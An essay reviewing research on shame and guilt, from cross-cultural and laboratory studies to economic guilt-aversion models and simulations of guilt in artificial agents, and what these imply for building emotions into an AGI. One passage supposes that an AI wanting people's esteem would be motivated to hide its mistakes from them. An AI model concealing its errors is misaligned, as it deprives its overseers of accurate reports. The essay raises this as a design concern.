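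Shame in each country also correlated with disapproval in the other two, with an average correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.72 within the same country. Sznycer and colleagues think this is because people everywhere value many of the same things. In a further study, they added situations that they expected to be more shameful in India than in the United States, or the reverse. When disapproval differed between the two countries, shame no longer correlated with the foreign audience's disapproval.

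A second experiment checked whether any unpleasant emotion would give the same result. These are the correlations between each emotion and the audience's disapproval:

| Emotion | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Shame | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Sadness | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Shame followed disapproval much more closely than anxiety or sadness did, even though the situations that drew the most shame from one group also tended to draw the most anxiety and sadness from others. But neither is a very demanding comparison, and guilt would have been a harder one. Sznycer and colleagues left guilt out because people may use "guilt" and "shame" as synonyms, so the study can't show that shame follows disapproval more closely than guilt does.

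Americans, Indians and Israelis have a good deal of contact with each other, so they might have picked up the same ideas about shame. Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, repeated the study with 899 people in 15 small communities, including herders in Mongolia, farmers in Nepal and fishers in Mauritius. They used 12 situations, such as stealing from the community or being ugly. The correlation between shame and local disapproval averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. The correlation between shame and disapproval in the other communities averaged 0.69. Living near each other, speaking similar languages or sharing a religion did not explain how alike two communities were.

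Each of the 15 correlations is based on only 12 points, so any single one is imprecise. A correlation of 0.84, for example, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95. The agreement across all 15 is more impressive. The researchers also worded the situations broadly ("He is lazy" rather than "He fishes only once a week"), which made agreement between cultures more likely. They relied on local translations of "shame", so if Kollareth and colleagues are right about Spanish and Malayalam, people in different places may have been rating somewhat different feelings.

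Sznycer and colleagues admit that they measured how badly people viewed someone in each situation, not how much that view had worsened. They expect the two to go together, which seems reasonable.

The more serious problem is that people who live together share standards. Someone who thinks stealing is terrible will look down on a thief and also judge themselves harshly if they steal. Average disapproval and average shame would then rise together even if nobody who felt ashamed cared what others thought. The higher correlation with local audiences doesn't rule this out, because neighbours share standards with each other more than with strangers. So these results fit the self-judgement account about as well as Sznycer's own account.

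A fairer test would use people who disagree with their neighbours. For example, a strict vegetarian living in a village of hunters might secretly eat some meat. She should feel ashamed of eating it if shame depends on her own judgement of herself, but ashamed of usually refusing it if shame depends on her neighbours' judgement. Researchers can't make this comparison when separate groups rate shame and disapproval, because they don't know what the people in the shame group disapproved of.

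### People who did nothing wrong

Robertson and colleagues looked for people who had met their own standards but whom others thought badly of. They begin with Joseph Dick, a US Navy seaman accused of a rape and murder in 1998. He confessed after aggressive interrogation, served 12 years, and told the victim's family publicly how ashamed he was. He had been on duty aboard his ship when the crime happened, and the DNA matched another man, who said he had acted alone. The case is not clear, though, because by then Dick had come to believe he was responsible. A better example is the shame some wrongly convicted people feel even though they never doubt their innocence.

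In the first experiment, American adults imagined working as a waiter in a bar where the staff pool their tips. The waiter needs change, so he puts a $50 bill into the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller notes. He does nothing wrong in any version of the story. In one version, he is alone. In another, two colleagues come in as he takes out the money, but they are looking for a lost phone and may not have noticed. In a third, they stare straight at him.

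People expected to feel more shame when the colleagues might have seen than when the waiter was alone (p = .02). They expected somewhat more still when the colleagues stared, though that difference could be chance (p = .09). Scores on a nine-item scale of reactions, such as wanting to avoid eye contact or to leave at once, rose more clearly at each step. But those reactions are not unique to shame, since someone about to be accused of theft might want to leave out of fear or just embarrassment.

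The second experiment put people in real groups and led some of them to believe that the others had rejected them. Robertson and colleagues had 57 female undergraduates get to know each other in groups of four to six, then earn tokens in separate cubicles. Each woman could keep her tokens or put them into a common pot. In a group of four, each token in the pot became 1.5 tokens, which the group shared equally, so a woman who gave one token got back only 0.375. Each woman was led to believe that the others had given all their tokens. On average, the women gave 67% of their tokens.

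They then heard whether the others wanted to keep working with them, which the researchers had decided at random. Half heard that everyone did, while the rest heard that nobody did and read comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help."

The rejected women felt more ashamed than the accepted ones (r = .37, p = .005), and how much they had given made no detectable difference to their shame. Of the 25 women who had given every token, and so couldn't have done more for the group, 13 happened to be rejected, and the effect on their shame was almost the same size (r = .33). This result is shaky because it comes from so few people. Its p-value of .055 is also from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about .11.

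The experiment is good evidence that shame does not require wrongdoing, but weaker evidence that wrongdoing makes no difference to it. With a sample this small, the true correlation between giving less and feeling ashamed could be as high as about .3. The rules also allowed the women to keep their tokens, so those who did may not have thought it was wrong.

Supporters of the self-judgement account could reply that a woman who gave everything and was still rejected might conclude that the others had disliked her when they were getting to know each other, and that she is unlikeable. Rejection would then cause shame by lowering her opinion of herself. Robertson and colleagues measured how devalued the women felt, which statistically accounted for part of the effect, but they did not measure how the women judged themselves. Even if this reply is correct, the woman's low opinion of herself would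 have come from other people's opinions of her, whereas Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek held that self-judgement comes first.

It is also unclear whether the women felt shame in particular. They rated one statement about shame, "I feel ashamed", along with 14 other emotions, and the article reports results only for shame. *Resolving the paradox of shame* (Gausel, Vignoles and Leach, 2016) distinguished between shame, inferiority and rejection in two experiments that put people's social image at risk. Given that distinction, women who had just heard that nobody wanted them might have felt rejected and called it shame.

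### Can self-judgement and devaluation both be right?

Sznycer thinks so. He describes judging oneself as the mind's way of dealing with the problem of being valued. People eat because they are hungry, even though hunger exists to keep them alive. Similarly, the driver may be ashamed because he thinks he is careless, even if people evolved that kind of self-criticism to protect their place among others.

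If shame is to steer people away from a bad choice, it has to come before anyone reacts, so people must estimate others' reactions for themselves. This would explain why people feel ashamed of secrets. Sznycer and colleagues defend their use of imagined situations on the same grounds, arguing that anticipated shame is what should track disapproval and so is the right thing to measure.

The defence works for shame as a deterrent. It doesn't cover shame after the event, when a person is deciding whether to hide or make amends. People may be bad at predicting how they will feel then. Imagined situations also mix the possible causes of shame. Stealing from the community is wrong, can ruin a person's social position and makes others value them less, so any of these could explain a high shame rating for it.

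Reconciling the two accounts this way makes Sznycer's harder to test. If private shame counts as an estimate of what others would think, it is no longer evidence against Sznycer's account, and it is hard to see what private episode would be evidence against it.

### Rank or devaluation?

The accounts differ most clearly in unusual situations. The table shows whether each would lead you to expect shame.

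| Situation | Shame as self-judgement | Shame as low rank | Shame as being valued less |
|---|---|---|---|
| You break your own rule and nobody will ever know | Yes | Only if you imagine a critic | Little |
| Your equals wrongly believe you cheated them | No | No | Yes |
| You meet a very powerful person who thinks well of you | No | Yes | No |
| Your trainees stop respecting you, but you keep your post and think you acted well | No | No | Yes, if you need their help |

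Robertson's experiments are about the second situation, and the results favour the view that shame responds to being valued less. The women who had supposedly rejected the participants were fellow students with no authority over anyone. Robertson and colleagues also point out that women who gave everything had broken no norm of cooperation, which makes their shame hard to explain as Fessler's newer kind. But Robertson and colleagues say they did not design the studies to choose between evolutionary theories. A woman rejected by a whole group may also feel that she now ranks lowest in it, and nobody asked the participants about that.

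Fessler's villager in front of an official would be an example of the third situation, and he would count as evidence for rank if the official really did think well of him. It is hard to be sure of this from people's descriptions of their feelings, since poor or uneducated people may reasonably suspect that powerful people look down on them.

Some other evidence that might seem to favour rank fits both accounts. If shame is about submission, people should be more ashamed in front of someone powerful. Sznycer and colleagues expect the same, but because a powerful person can do more harm to someone they don't value. They also accept that ashamed people signal submission, and interpret the lowered head as a sign that the person will put up with worse treatment.

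Friendship is more useful for telling the accounts apart, because friends are roughly equals. If shame protects relationships, it should be stronger where lost friends are hard to replace. Comparisons of Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom support this. People who found it harder to form new relationships were more prone to shame in front of friends, but not in front of strangers. This difficulty partly explained why the Japanese were the most shame-prone of the three. Rank theory does not obviously predict this pattern.

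None of these studies changes a person's rank while keeping constant how much others value them. Researchers could do this by drawing lots to decide which members of a group become bosses and which become assistants, since losing a lottery gives nobody a reason to think less of you. They would then tell some people in each role that the others wanted to keep working with them, and tell the rest that the others didn't. If assistants felt more ashamed than bosses even when told the others wanted to keep working with them, Gilbert and Fessler would have much stronger support than they have now.

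Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence leans towards the view that being valued less is enough to cause shame, and that rank is one of the things that affect how much people are valued. If so, shame would be harder to leave out of an AGI than it first appears, because a machine that didn't care about rank but wanted particular people to keep valuing it would still have a motive to hide its mistakes from them.

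## Does guilt also depend on how others see us?

Guilt looks more private than shame, because people can feel guilty about something nobody else will ever discover. But they feel it mostly towards people they are close to, and how guilty they feel can change with what the victim says or expects.

### Guilt between people

Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton made the best-known case for guilt as a social emotion. For *Personal Narratives About Guilt* (1995), they collected people's accounts of wronging somebody and of trying to make someone feel guilty. People mostly felt guilty about wronging valued partners in close relationships, such as by neglecting them, failing to meet an obligation or acting selfishly. Those who felt guilty were more likely to say they had apologised, confessed or changed how they behaved.

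The same three psychologists had reviewed earlier research in 1994 and argued that guilt happens between people as much as inside them. They concluded that it is strongest and most common in communal relationships. For example, people feel guiltier about forgetting a friend's birthday than a dentist's. The pattern could arise simply because people have more chances to let down those they live with, and those people are more likely to complain.

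Baumeister and colleagues also thought that guilt is a way to influence others, especially for the less powerful partner. A grandmother can't force her grandson to visit, but she can tell him how long the weekend was. If guilt makes him visit, she gets her way without having any power over him. He also shares the distress, because he now feels bad too. The chapter *Making Someone Feel Guilty* classes this as an aversive way of treating people, since it works by inflicting a feeling they would rather avoid.

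Making someone feel guilty can give a less powerful person influence over a more powerful one. A grandmother who complains of a lonely weekend can influence her grandson this way because he cares about her, and a stranger with the same complaint would influence him much less. But this doesn't show whether he feels guilty because he wants her to go on loving him or just because he doesn't want her to be lonely.

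### Putting too little weight on someone

An evolutionary account of guilt favours the second reading. Sznycer's *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* starts from the fact that we lose indirectly when relatives, friends and others whose fortunes are tied to ours lose something. We therefore evolved to give their welfare some weight, and guilt raises that weight when it is too low.

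Suppose a man can avoid a tiresome job, worth 10 to him in some unit, by leaving it to his sister, who would find it a burden of 30. If he counts her costs at a quarter of his own, her burden weighs 7.5 with him, and he leaves her the job. If guilt then raises the weight to a half, the same burden counts as 15, and next time he does the job himself. He might also have made a different mistake. He could have given her costs the proper weight of a half but believed that the job would burden her by only 15, which again comes to 7.5. In that case guilt should correct his estimate of what the job costs her. (The numbers are made up.)

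This calculation does not include what the sister thinks of him. Sznycer therefore expects guilt even when the victim does not notice or protest, when the victim is an infant who could never retaliate, and when there is nobody else to think badly of the wrongdoer. He cites evidence that guilt, unlike shame, arises reliably when only the wrongdoer knows about the offence. He also notes that making people feel guilty increases generosity among selfish people but not among those who are already generous, which fits his account because generous people have less to correct.

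On this account, guilt also has a natural end, because its function is complete once the man gives his sister's welfare more weight. Shame can continue after she forgives him, because other people who heard what he did may still think less of him. Sznycer illustrates the difference with infidelity. Someone who would feel both guilt and shame might stay faithful, while someone who would feel only shame might have the affair and hide it.

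That example is hard to reconcile with another of his claims, that guilt follows accidental wrongs rather than intentional ones. He reasons that a person who deliberately harms someone unimportant to them has made no mistake about that person's value. But affairs are seldom accidents, and people feel guilty about them. Sznycer could say that the unfaithful person knew what they were doing and still undervalued their partner, but he would then have to accept that guilt can follow many deliberate wrongs.

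Acceptance could still affect guilt by determining whose welfare counts. A friend who has stopped caring about you is worth less to you in evolutionary terms, so we would expect you to feel less guilty about neglecting them, even if you never think about whether they accept you.

### When the victim forgives or blames

If guilt were mainly a fear of losing the victim's goodwill, forgiveness should relieve it and blame should make it worse. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *The mutuality of social emotions*, tested this with a game much like the one Zhu and colleagues used later. They scanned students in Shanghai during the game and got usable data from 27. They then repeated the experiment without the scanner on 30 students in Beijing.

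As in Zhu's game, the other players were actors, and misjudging a picture of dots supposedly gave somebody an electric shock. Each student played with one of three others per round, without knowing which. After a mild or severe shock, the victim supposedly reported an attitude on a scale from −4 (blame) to 4 (forgiveness), which a computer had chosen in advance. In a third of the rounds, the student also divided 10 points, worth 2 yuan each, with the victim. The victim supposedly knew nothing about this division, whereas Zhu's students expected the victim to learn how they had behaved.

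Before playing, 89% of the Shanghai students predicted that the victim would blame them for a severe shock, and 70% predicted that the victim would forgive a mild one. Afterwards they rated how they had felt in each situation, from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| Shock and victim's attitude | Guilt, Shanghai | Guilt, Beijing | Anger, Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, forgives | 4.93 | 4.87 | 1.04 |
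| Severe, neutral | 3.74 | 3.17 | 1.44 |
| Severe, blames | 4.41 | 4.47 | 2.33 |
| Mild, forgives | 3.48 | 3.97 | 1.15 |
| Mild, neutral | 2.93 | 2.93 | 1.22 |
| Mild, blames | 2.15 | 2.29 | 4.11 |

After a severe shock, students felt guiltier when the victim forgave them than when the victim was neutral. After a mild shock, blame reduced their guilt and made them angry. Gao and colleagues attribute both results to surprise. Students who expected blame after a severe shock but were forgiven were treated better than they deserved, which made them feel worse about what they had done. Those who expected forgiveness after a mild shock but were blamed thought the punishment excessive.

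The explanation works well for mild shocks but less well for severe ones. After a severe shock, students who got the blame they expected felt at least as guilty as students who got a neutral response, which was better than they expected. The difference could be chance in Shanghai (4.41 for blame against 3.74 for a neutral response), but it was larger in Beijing (4.47 against 3.17). Forgiveness did not clearly produce more guilt than blame. Students seem to have felt guiltier when the victim blamed or forgave them than when the victim didn't seem to mind much either way.

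Gao and colleagues also found that guilt rose with how much more favorable each attitude was than the student had predicted. But students expected worse reactions to severe shocks, so the same attitude exceeded their prediction by more after a severe shock than after a mild one. Severe shocks make people feel guiltier anyway, which would produce some of the correlation even if exceeding the prediction had no effect on guilt.

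Even so, the experiment is fairly good evidence against the idea that guilt is a fear of losing the victim's goodwill. The students who had kept that goodwill felt at least as guilty as those who had lost it, and they gave away slightly more. Furukawa, Nakashima and Morinaga (2021), in *Does victim forgiveness relieve perpetrator guilt?*, also found that forgiveness did not reduce guilt in two studies of Japanese students. Their statistical tests favoured the conclusion that there was no effect over the possibility that the studies had missed one. Forgiven students rated themselves as less moral than the person who forgave them. The victims in these studies forgave indirectly, with remarks like "that's okay", so an explicit "I forgive you" might have had more effect.

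Blame works differently when it comes from someone close. In *Guilt in Response to Blame from Others*, Parkinson and Illingworth studied whether people feel guilty when blamed for something that was not their fault. For two weeks, 30 students recorded in a diary every time someone close to them blamed them, with or without good reason. They rated guilt and five other emotions from 1 to 9, and the instructions did not single out guilt.

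Twenty-five students recorded being blamed both fairly and unfairly. They rated their guilt at 5.6 on average when the blame was fair and 3.4 when it was unfair, though six rated it above the middle of the scale even when the blame was unfair. Students who blamed themselves more felt guiltier when the blame was fair (a correlation of .58), but the correlation was only .11 when it was unfair. Parkinson had earlier heard from a woman who felt guilty when a friend accused her of passing on a secret, although she had told nobody.

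In a further study, Parkinson and Illingworth asked people to recall occasions that varied in whether someone else blamed them and whether they blamed themselves. Blame from others increased guilt only when people did not blame themselves. The researchers think guilt without self-blame comes from wanting to repair the relationship, and in a study of only 14 students, they found that wanting to apologise predicted guilt even after allowing for self-blame. But people may also say "guilty" when they mean that they feel awful about a row.

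These results differ from Gao's, where blame for a small harm made people feel angry and less guilty. The most likely reason is that Gao's students were dealing with strangers whose good opinion they didn't need, while the diarists were dealing with friends and family. If so, acceptance matters to guilt mainly where people already have a relationship they could lose.

In *Guilt in Social Interaction*, a master's thesis from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Zhao (2026) compared how guilt and shame relate to what we think others feel. In an online game, 121 people judged dots alongside a supposed partner, who had to look at an unpleasant picture if either of them got it wrong. Participants rated their own guilt and shame and guessed how the partner felt. Zhao measured how much each rating rose when the mistake was the participant's alone instead of shared. The increase in guilt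 correlated at .34 with the increase in the partner's guessed anger and at .29 with the increase in guessed disappointment. For shame, the correlations were .26 and .23.

Here, guilt followed the partner's expected feelings at least as closely as shame did, which is a problem for the view that only shame attends to other people's opinions. But participants who thought they had done something worse would both feel guiltier and expect more anger, even if neither caused the other. Expecting someone to be angry is also partly a way of recognising that you have hurt them, so a person could attend closely to the partner's anger out of concern for the partner rather than for their own standing.

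### Being better off than others

Some guilt seems to require no wrongdoing. People who keep their jobs when colleagues lose theirs often say they feel guilty, as do survivors of disasters. Baumeister and colleagues counted being unfairly better off as an ordinary cause of guilt, alongside doing wrong. *Forgive Them for I Have Sinned* gives a reason for grouping the two. In one of its four studies, the researchers made some people feel guilty about harm and others about inequity. Both groups became more forgiving of other people's wrongs, apparently because they identified more with the wrongdoers.

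This guilt depends on comparison in a way that guilt about harm does not. A woman who keeps her job when a colleague loses theirs has to notice that she has more than her colleague, and if she had lost her job too, she would have nothing to feel guilty about. Unlike someone who wants rank, she is uncomfortable being ahead and might give up some of her advantage.

Comparing themselves with others can also put guilt-prone people off working with them. Sznycer cites research in which guilt discouraged people from partnering with those more productive than themselves. They would have got more out of the partnership than they put in, and perhaps let the partner down. Guilt-prone people may therefore pay quite close attention to where they stand relative to others, at least in ability.

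Some of this may not be guilt. The woman who kept her job feels guilt, strictly speaking, only if she believes she took something from her colleague. Otherwise she feels discomfort at an unfair outcome. Someone could lack that discomfort and still feel terrible about breaking a colleague's wrist.

### Letting people down

Economists have built a more exact model of how guilt might depend on others. They call it guilt aversion, and the usual version comes from Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007), in *Guilt in Games*. People bear a cost for giving others less than they believe those others expect:

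cost of guilt = θ × max(0, E − x)

E is what the other person expects to receive, x is what they actually receive, and θ (theta) is how sensitive the giver is to guilt. The "max" makes the penalty zero when the other person gets at least as much as they expected. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

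Suppose a trustee holds 12 coins and the truster expects 6 back. If the trustee keeps everything, the result is worth 12 − 6θ to them, where θ is their sensitivity to guilt. If they share equally, they have 6 coins and no guilt. Sharing is better when θ is greater than 1, because 6 is then more than 12 − 6θ. Below that, the 6 extra coins outweigh the guilt.

The same trustee would treat trusters differently depending on what they expect. Each coin handed over costs the trustee 1 and reduces their guilt by θ, until the truster has what they expected. A trustee with a θ of 1.5 therefore gives 6 coins to someone who expects 6, gives 2 to someone who expects 2, and keeps all 12 if the truster expects nothing. An unattractive feature of the model is that people who have learned to expect little get little, and trustees can avoid guilt by persuading others not to count on them. Guilt aversion also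 differs from guilt at being better off, since a trustee who keeps all 12 coins from a truster who expected nothing feels no guilt in this model, despite ending up far ahead.

Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) used guilt aversion to explain when people lie. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy, one player knew how much two options would pay and told a receiver, who did not know, which option was better for the receiver. The table shows what each player earned from honesty and from lying if the receiver followed the advice. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the receiver expects $10.

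| Version | Honest: sender, receiver | Lie: sender, receiver | Sender lies if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 1 |
| 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 2 |

In version 2, for instance, the lie earns the sender one extra dollar and leaves the receiver $5 short of what they expected, so lying is worthwhile only if 5θ is less than 1. In version 1, the receiver is disappointed even if the sender is honest, and the lie adds only a dollar to the disappointment. The model therefore implies that lying should be most common in version 3 and rarest in version 2, as Gneezy found. It also explains why people who hate lying will bluff at poker, where nobody expects the truth, so nobody feels let down.

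Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg provided the best-known direct evidence in 2006. In their game, one player decided whether to trust a second player, who could then take advantage. Promises from the second player increased both trust and cooperation, and most second players acted as though they disliked disappointing the first player's expectations. But people may also keep promises because they dislike breaking their word, whatever others expect. Christoph Vanberg tested the two explanations against each other in 2008, and his results favoured the dislike of breaking promises.

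Studies that ask people what they think others expect have a further problem. People may assume that others are like them, so generous people may think others expect more generosity than selfish people do. Beliefs about expectations would then correlate with generosity even if nobody cared about disappointing anyone. To avoid this problem, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked the receiving players what they expected and passed their answers on to the deciding players. Knowing what the other person expected made almost no difference to how generous the deciding players were.

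That is strong evidence against the formula as a general account of generosity. It's weaker evidence about guilt, because people may find it presumptuous when a stranger says they expect half the money. People might still feel guilty about disappointing an expectation they had encouraged, for example by making a promise.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also described "guilt from blame", which depends more directly on how others see us. People with "simple guilt" dislike letting others down, while people with guilt from blame dislike others thinking that they meant to. The two differ when the victim can't be sure what happened. Suppose the trustee keeps all 12 coins and says the bank lost the payment, and the truster thinks there is an even chance that this is true. Simple guilt still lowers the trustee's utility by 6θ, but guilt from blame lowers it by only about 3θ, so a trustee with guilt from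 blame shares only if θ is greater than 2. Battigalli and Dufwenberg set out the conditions under which the two versions lead to the same result, and stress that much depends on what the players know at the end of the game.

Charness and Dufwenberg found some support for guilt from blame in 2011. In another partnership game, players cooperated about 10% more when their partner was certain to see an opportunistic choice than when it could go unnoticed. Most of the cooperation did not depend on being seen, though, and people who cooperate because their partner is watching may be avoiding shame.

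### Answering for what you did

Some philosophers think that guilt involves other people by its nature, for a reason that has little to do with expectations or affection. Dill and Darwall, in *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, build on P. F. Strawson's idea that blaming a person is a way of holding them to a demand. Someone who blames you wants you not only to feel bad but also to admit that the demand was fair and that you ignored it. Someone who feels contempt for you isn't asking for a reply. Dill and Darwall say that in shame we adopt other people's contempt for us, whereas guilt "reciprocates blame by acknowledging the legitimacy of its implicit demand".

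On this view, a guilty person wants to hold themselves accountable. To do so, they must accept that they did wrong, feel guilty about it and take on the standard they broke. They often also confess, accept punishment, compensate the victim and show others that they mean to do better. Dill and Darwall note that several of these steps need other people, so a person can't always hold themselves accountable alone.

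On this account, guilt need not depend on social standing, because it depends on whether blame would be justified, and an act can deserve blame when nobody knows about it. The relationship is also between equals, in that a trainee has as much right as a director not to have a load dropped on her. A driver who feels guilty towards her is recognising her standing and need not worry about his own.

Dill and Darwall's account handles some cases badly. The woman whose friend wrongly accused her had done nothing to answer for, so they would have to say either that she half believed the charge or that her feeling was not really guilt. They also tie guilt to wrongs committed without excuse, but drivers who hit a child they could not have seen often feel terrible guilt. In De Hooge's experiments, people felt less guilty once somebody else had repaired the damage, even though they had not answered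 for it themselves. That is easier to explain if they cared about the harm than if they wanted to hold themselves to account.

### Rank, reputation and acceptance

Guilt depends least on rank, except for guilt at being better off, which requires a comparison with others. Guilt can also give the weaker partner influence over the stronger, and concern for rank may even reduce it. *Empathy expectations* reports an experiment in which the victim forgave 204 offenders and refused to forgive 203 others. The unforgiven offenders felt a greater threat to their status and power, and felt more like victims themselves, while the forgiven ones judged their own offence to be more serious. Because the experiment varied forgiveness rather than rank, it doesn't show that a threat to status reduces guilt, but guilt did not rise with the threat to status.

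Guilt also depends on reputation, but only weakly. Gao's students divided money with the victim without the victim knowing, and gave away about half of it in Shanghai and around a quarter in Beijing. Students might share money with a stranger out of fairness, but they gave more after a severe shock than after a mild one. Guilt can still help a person's reputation. Parkinson and Illingworth mention an experiment in which women set lower fines for motorists who expressed remorse. The evidence for guilt from blame suggests that some people care what the victim infers, and that concern is hard to distinguish from shame.

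The case is much less clear for acceptance. People feel guiltiest towards those they are close to, and being blamed by them can make people feel guilty even when they have done nothing wrong. Acceptance may also make guilt easier to bear. Daubman, McCabe and colleagues (2020) found that people with low self-esteem took more responsibility and blamed the victim less when they recalled or imagined being forgiven than when they were not forgiven. The researchers think forgiveness reassured them that they were still accepted as moral people, so they had less need to protect themselves by blaming someone else. Wenzel, Harous and colleagues (2023), in *Does victims' forgiveness help offenders to forgive themselves?*, similarly argue that forgiveness helps offenders work through their guilt when it shows that the victim believes the two of them share the same values.

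In these cases acceptance seems to help people face their guilt, but the guilt seems to be about something else. Alternatively, people may feel guilty because they are afraid of losing the relationship. Both explanations fit most of the evidence, because we usually want acceptance from the people we care about. They lead to different predictions when the victim can't accept or reject anyone. Sznycer expects a parent to feel guilty about neglecting a baby who will never know. Similarly, most people would expect a daughter to feel guilty about losing patience with a father too confused to recognise her, but none of these experiments put anyone in her position.

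## What happened when guilt was built into artificial agents?

Researchers can't remove a person's wish to be accepted to see whether guilt remains. They can come closer with artificial agents, because they decide what triggers an agent's "guilt" and what penalty it brings. In this work, "guilt" means a function, with no claim that the agent feels anything. It can include a record of harm done, a penalty that follows the harm, and a push to stop or make amends. Most systems so far have only some of these parts.

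### Simple agents that pay for defecting

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues have simulated guilt in populations of very simple agents. The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, add up their points, and tend to copy the strategies of agents that scored higher. They copy an agent that is one point ahead 73% of the time and one with the same score 50% of the time. Guilt lowers an agent's score, so one might expect it to die out.

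In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023), each agent has a counter that goes up when it defects. Some agents ignore the counter. Others defect in the first round and immediately give up some of their payoff to bring it back down. Of those, some cooperate for the rest of the game and others keep defecting. The partner receives none of the payoff they give up, so this is self-punishment rather than reparation. The partner gains only if the agent behaves better in later rounds.

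Agents with non-social guilt take a penalty for defecting and reform, whatever their partner is like. Agents with social guilt check their partner first. They take the penalty and reform if the partner has done nothing wrong, or has defected and is taking a penalty too, but not if the partner defects without guilt. Checking also lowers an agent's payoff, because the agent must find out what is going on inside its partner.

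Suppose each agent earns 1 point a round when both cooperate and nothing when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Let guilt cost 1 point, and let checking cost 0.1 for each round in which the agent defects. Over ten rounds, the agents on the left would score as follows:

| Agent | Partner has social guilt | Partner has non-social guilt | Partner always defects |
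|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt | 7.9 | 7.9 | −1 |
| Non-social guilt | 8 | 8 | −10 |
| Always defects | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Agents with social guilt keep defecting against defectors and cooperate with each other, so defectors gain nothing from them and social guilt can spread. But agents with non-social guilt don't lose points by checking their partners, so they can then displace the agents with social guilt. Once most agents have non-social guilt, a defector can take 18 points from each of them, and defection spreads again.

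When everyone plays everyone, Cimpeanu and colleagues found that social guilt becomes common if checking reduces an agent's payoff only slightly, while non-social guilt does not evolve. This agrees with the group's 2017 model. Han (2022) reports in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that, in the 2017 model, agents who relieved their guilt whatever their partners did lost out to agents without guilt, and cooperation thrived only when guilt was mutual.

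The number of points an agent loses to guilt also has to be about right. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point more than cooperating, so if guilt takes away only half a point, an agent does better to keep defecting. If the penalty is very large, agents who always cooperate start to replace the guilty ones because they never incur it, and defectors then exploit the cooperators. If everyone plays everyone, cooperation is highest when guilt takes away about as many points as cooperating does.

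Guilt does better when agents play only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a grid where each had four neighbours. With the payoffs above and only a small point deduction for checking, social guilt dominated when guilt took anywhere from about 1 to 8 points off an agent's score. They also tried networks of 1,000 agents in which a few had many connections, and non-social guilt became fairly common there when cooperation brought larger benefits. Agents with guilt formed clusters with each other and with cooperators, so they met fewer defectors.

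The group published a journal version in July 2025. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher who has modelled guilt but did not work on this study, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from any single simulation because each one depends on many assumptions. This one assumes that agents can tell whether a partner is taking a penalty for its guilt. If partners could fake it, social guilt would offer much less protection. The agents also never defect by accident, so the model leaves out the kind of harm that Sznycer thinks guilt is mainly for.

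"Social" guilt in these models has little to do with social standing. The agent checks whether its partner is guilty, but not what the partner thinks of it. Neither version of guilt involves rank, reputation or acceptance, though both kinds of agent succeed or fail by their scores relative to others. So at least in a toy model, a guilt-like rule can sustain cooperation without any concern for standing.

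Social guilt would be odd to copy into a real system, though. An AGI that had it would face no guilt penalty for harming people it judged to be remorseless, and it might judge them wrongly. Non-social guilt fails in the simulations because a guilty agent can reform only by cooperating until the game ends, even with a partner who keeps taking advantage. A more flexible agent could compensate its partner for the harm and then refuse to be exploited. That might remove much of the need to make guilt conditional, but none of the six simulated strategies does this.

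### Learners that avoid disappointing a partner

Cimpeanu's agents copy successful strategies but do not learn from their own experience. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues built guilt into agents that learn by trial and error. They added it to the reward function, the rule that scores each outcome for a learning system. Each agent's reward was its points from the game minus the economists' guilt-aversion penalty for disappointing a partner.

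The game was a Stag Hunt, in which two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 points each. If one goes after a hare while the other goes after the stag, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. If both go after hares, they get 2 each. Both do best by hunting the stag together, but each has to trust the other to do it, so agents who care about their own points can easily settle for hares.

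To calculate the penalty, an agent estimates the payoff its partner expects. It does this by estimating how likely the partner is to hunt the stag, and how likely the partner thinks the agent is to do the same. If both probabilities are 50%, the four possible outcomes are equally likely and the partner expects the average of the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2, which is 2.25.

Suppose the agent thinks the partner is about to chase a hare. If it does the same, it gets 2 points, but the partner falls 0.25 short of what it expected, so the agent loses 0.25 times its sensitivity to guilt. If it goes for the stag, it gets nothing but has let nobody down. It will prefer the stag if its sensitivity is above 8. This table works out the threshold for three levels of trust:

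| Chance of hunting the stag, for each hunter | What the partner expects | Sensitivity needed to choose the stag anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.12 | Above 2 |
| 50% | 2.25 | Above 8 |
| 20% | 1.92 | No amount is enough |

At 20%, the partner expects less than the 2 points from a hare, so the agent can chase hares without guilt. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents with such low initial expectations must first come to expect more during training.

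At higher levels of trust, a very guilt-averse agent will choose to get nothing rather than slightly disappoint its partner. This works when both hunters are guilt-averse, because both then hunt the stag. But a partner without guilt could hunt hares every time and collect 3 points, much as defectors profit from non-social guilt.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents to hunt on a small grid. When the agents started near the hares, those that cared only about their own points learned to chase hares. The guilt-averse ones learned to hunt the stag together, and did so faster than inequality-averse agents, which disliked unequal outcomes. When the agents started near the stag, the guilt-averse and inequality-averse ones did about equally well.

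These agents had to guess whether their partner expected them to cooperate, so they needed some idea of how others saw them. But they got no points for being trusted, and used the partner's opinion only to work out how disappointed the partner would be. This separates attending to other people's opinions from wanting those opinions to be good, which is hard to do in experiments with people.

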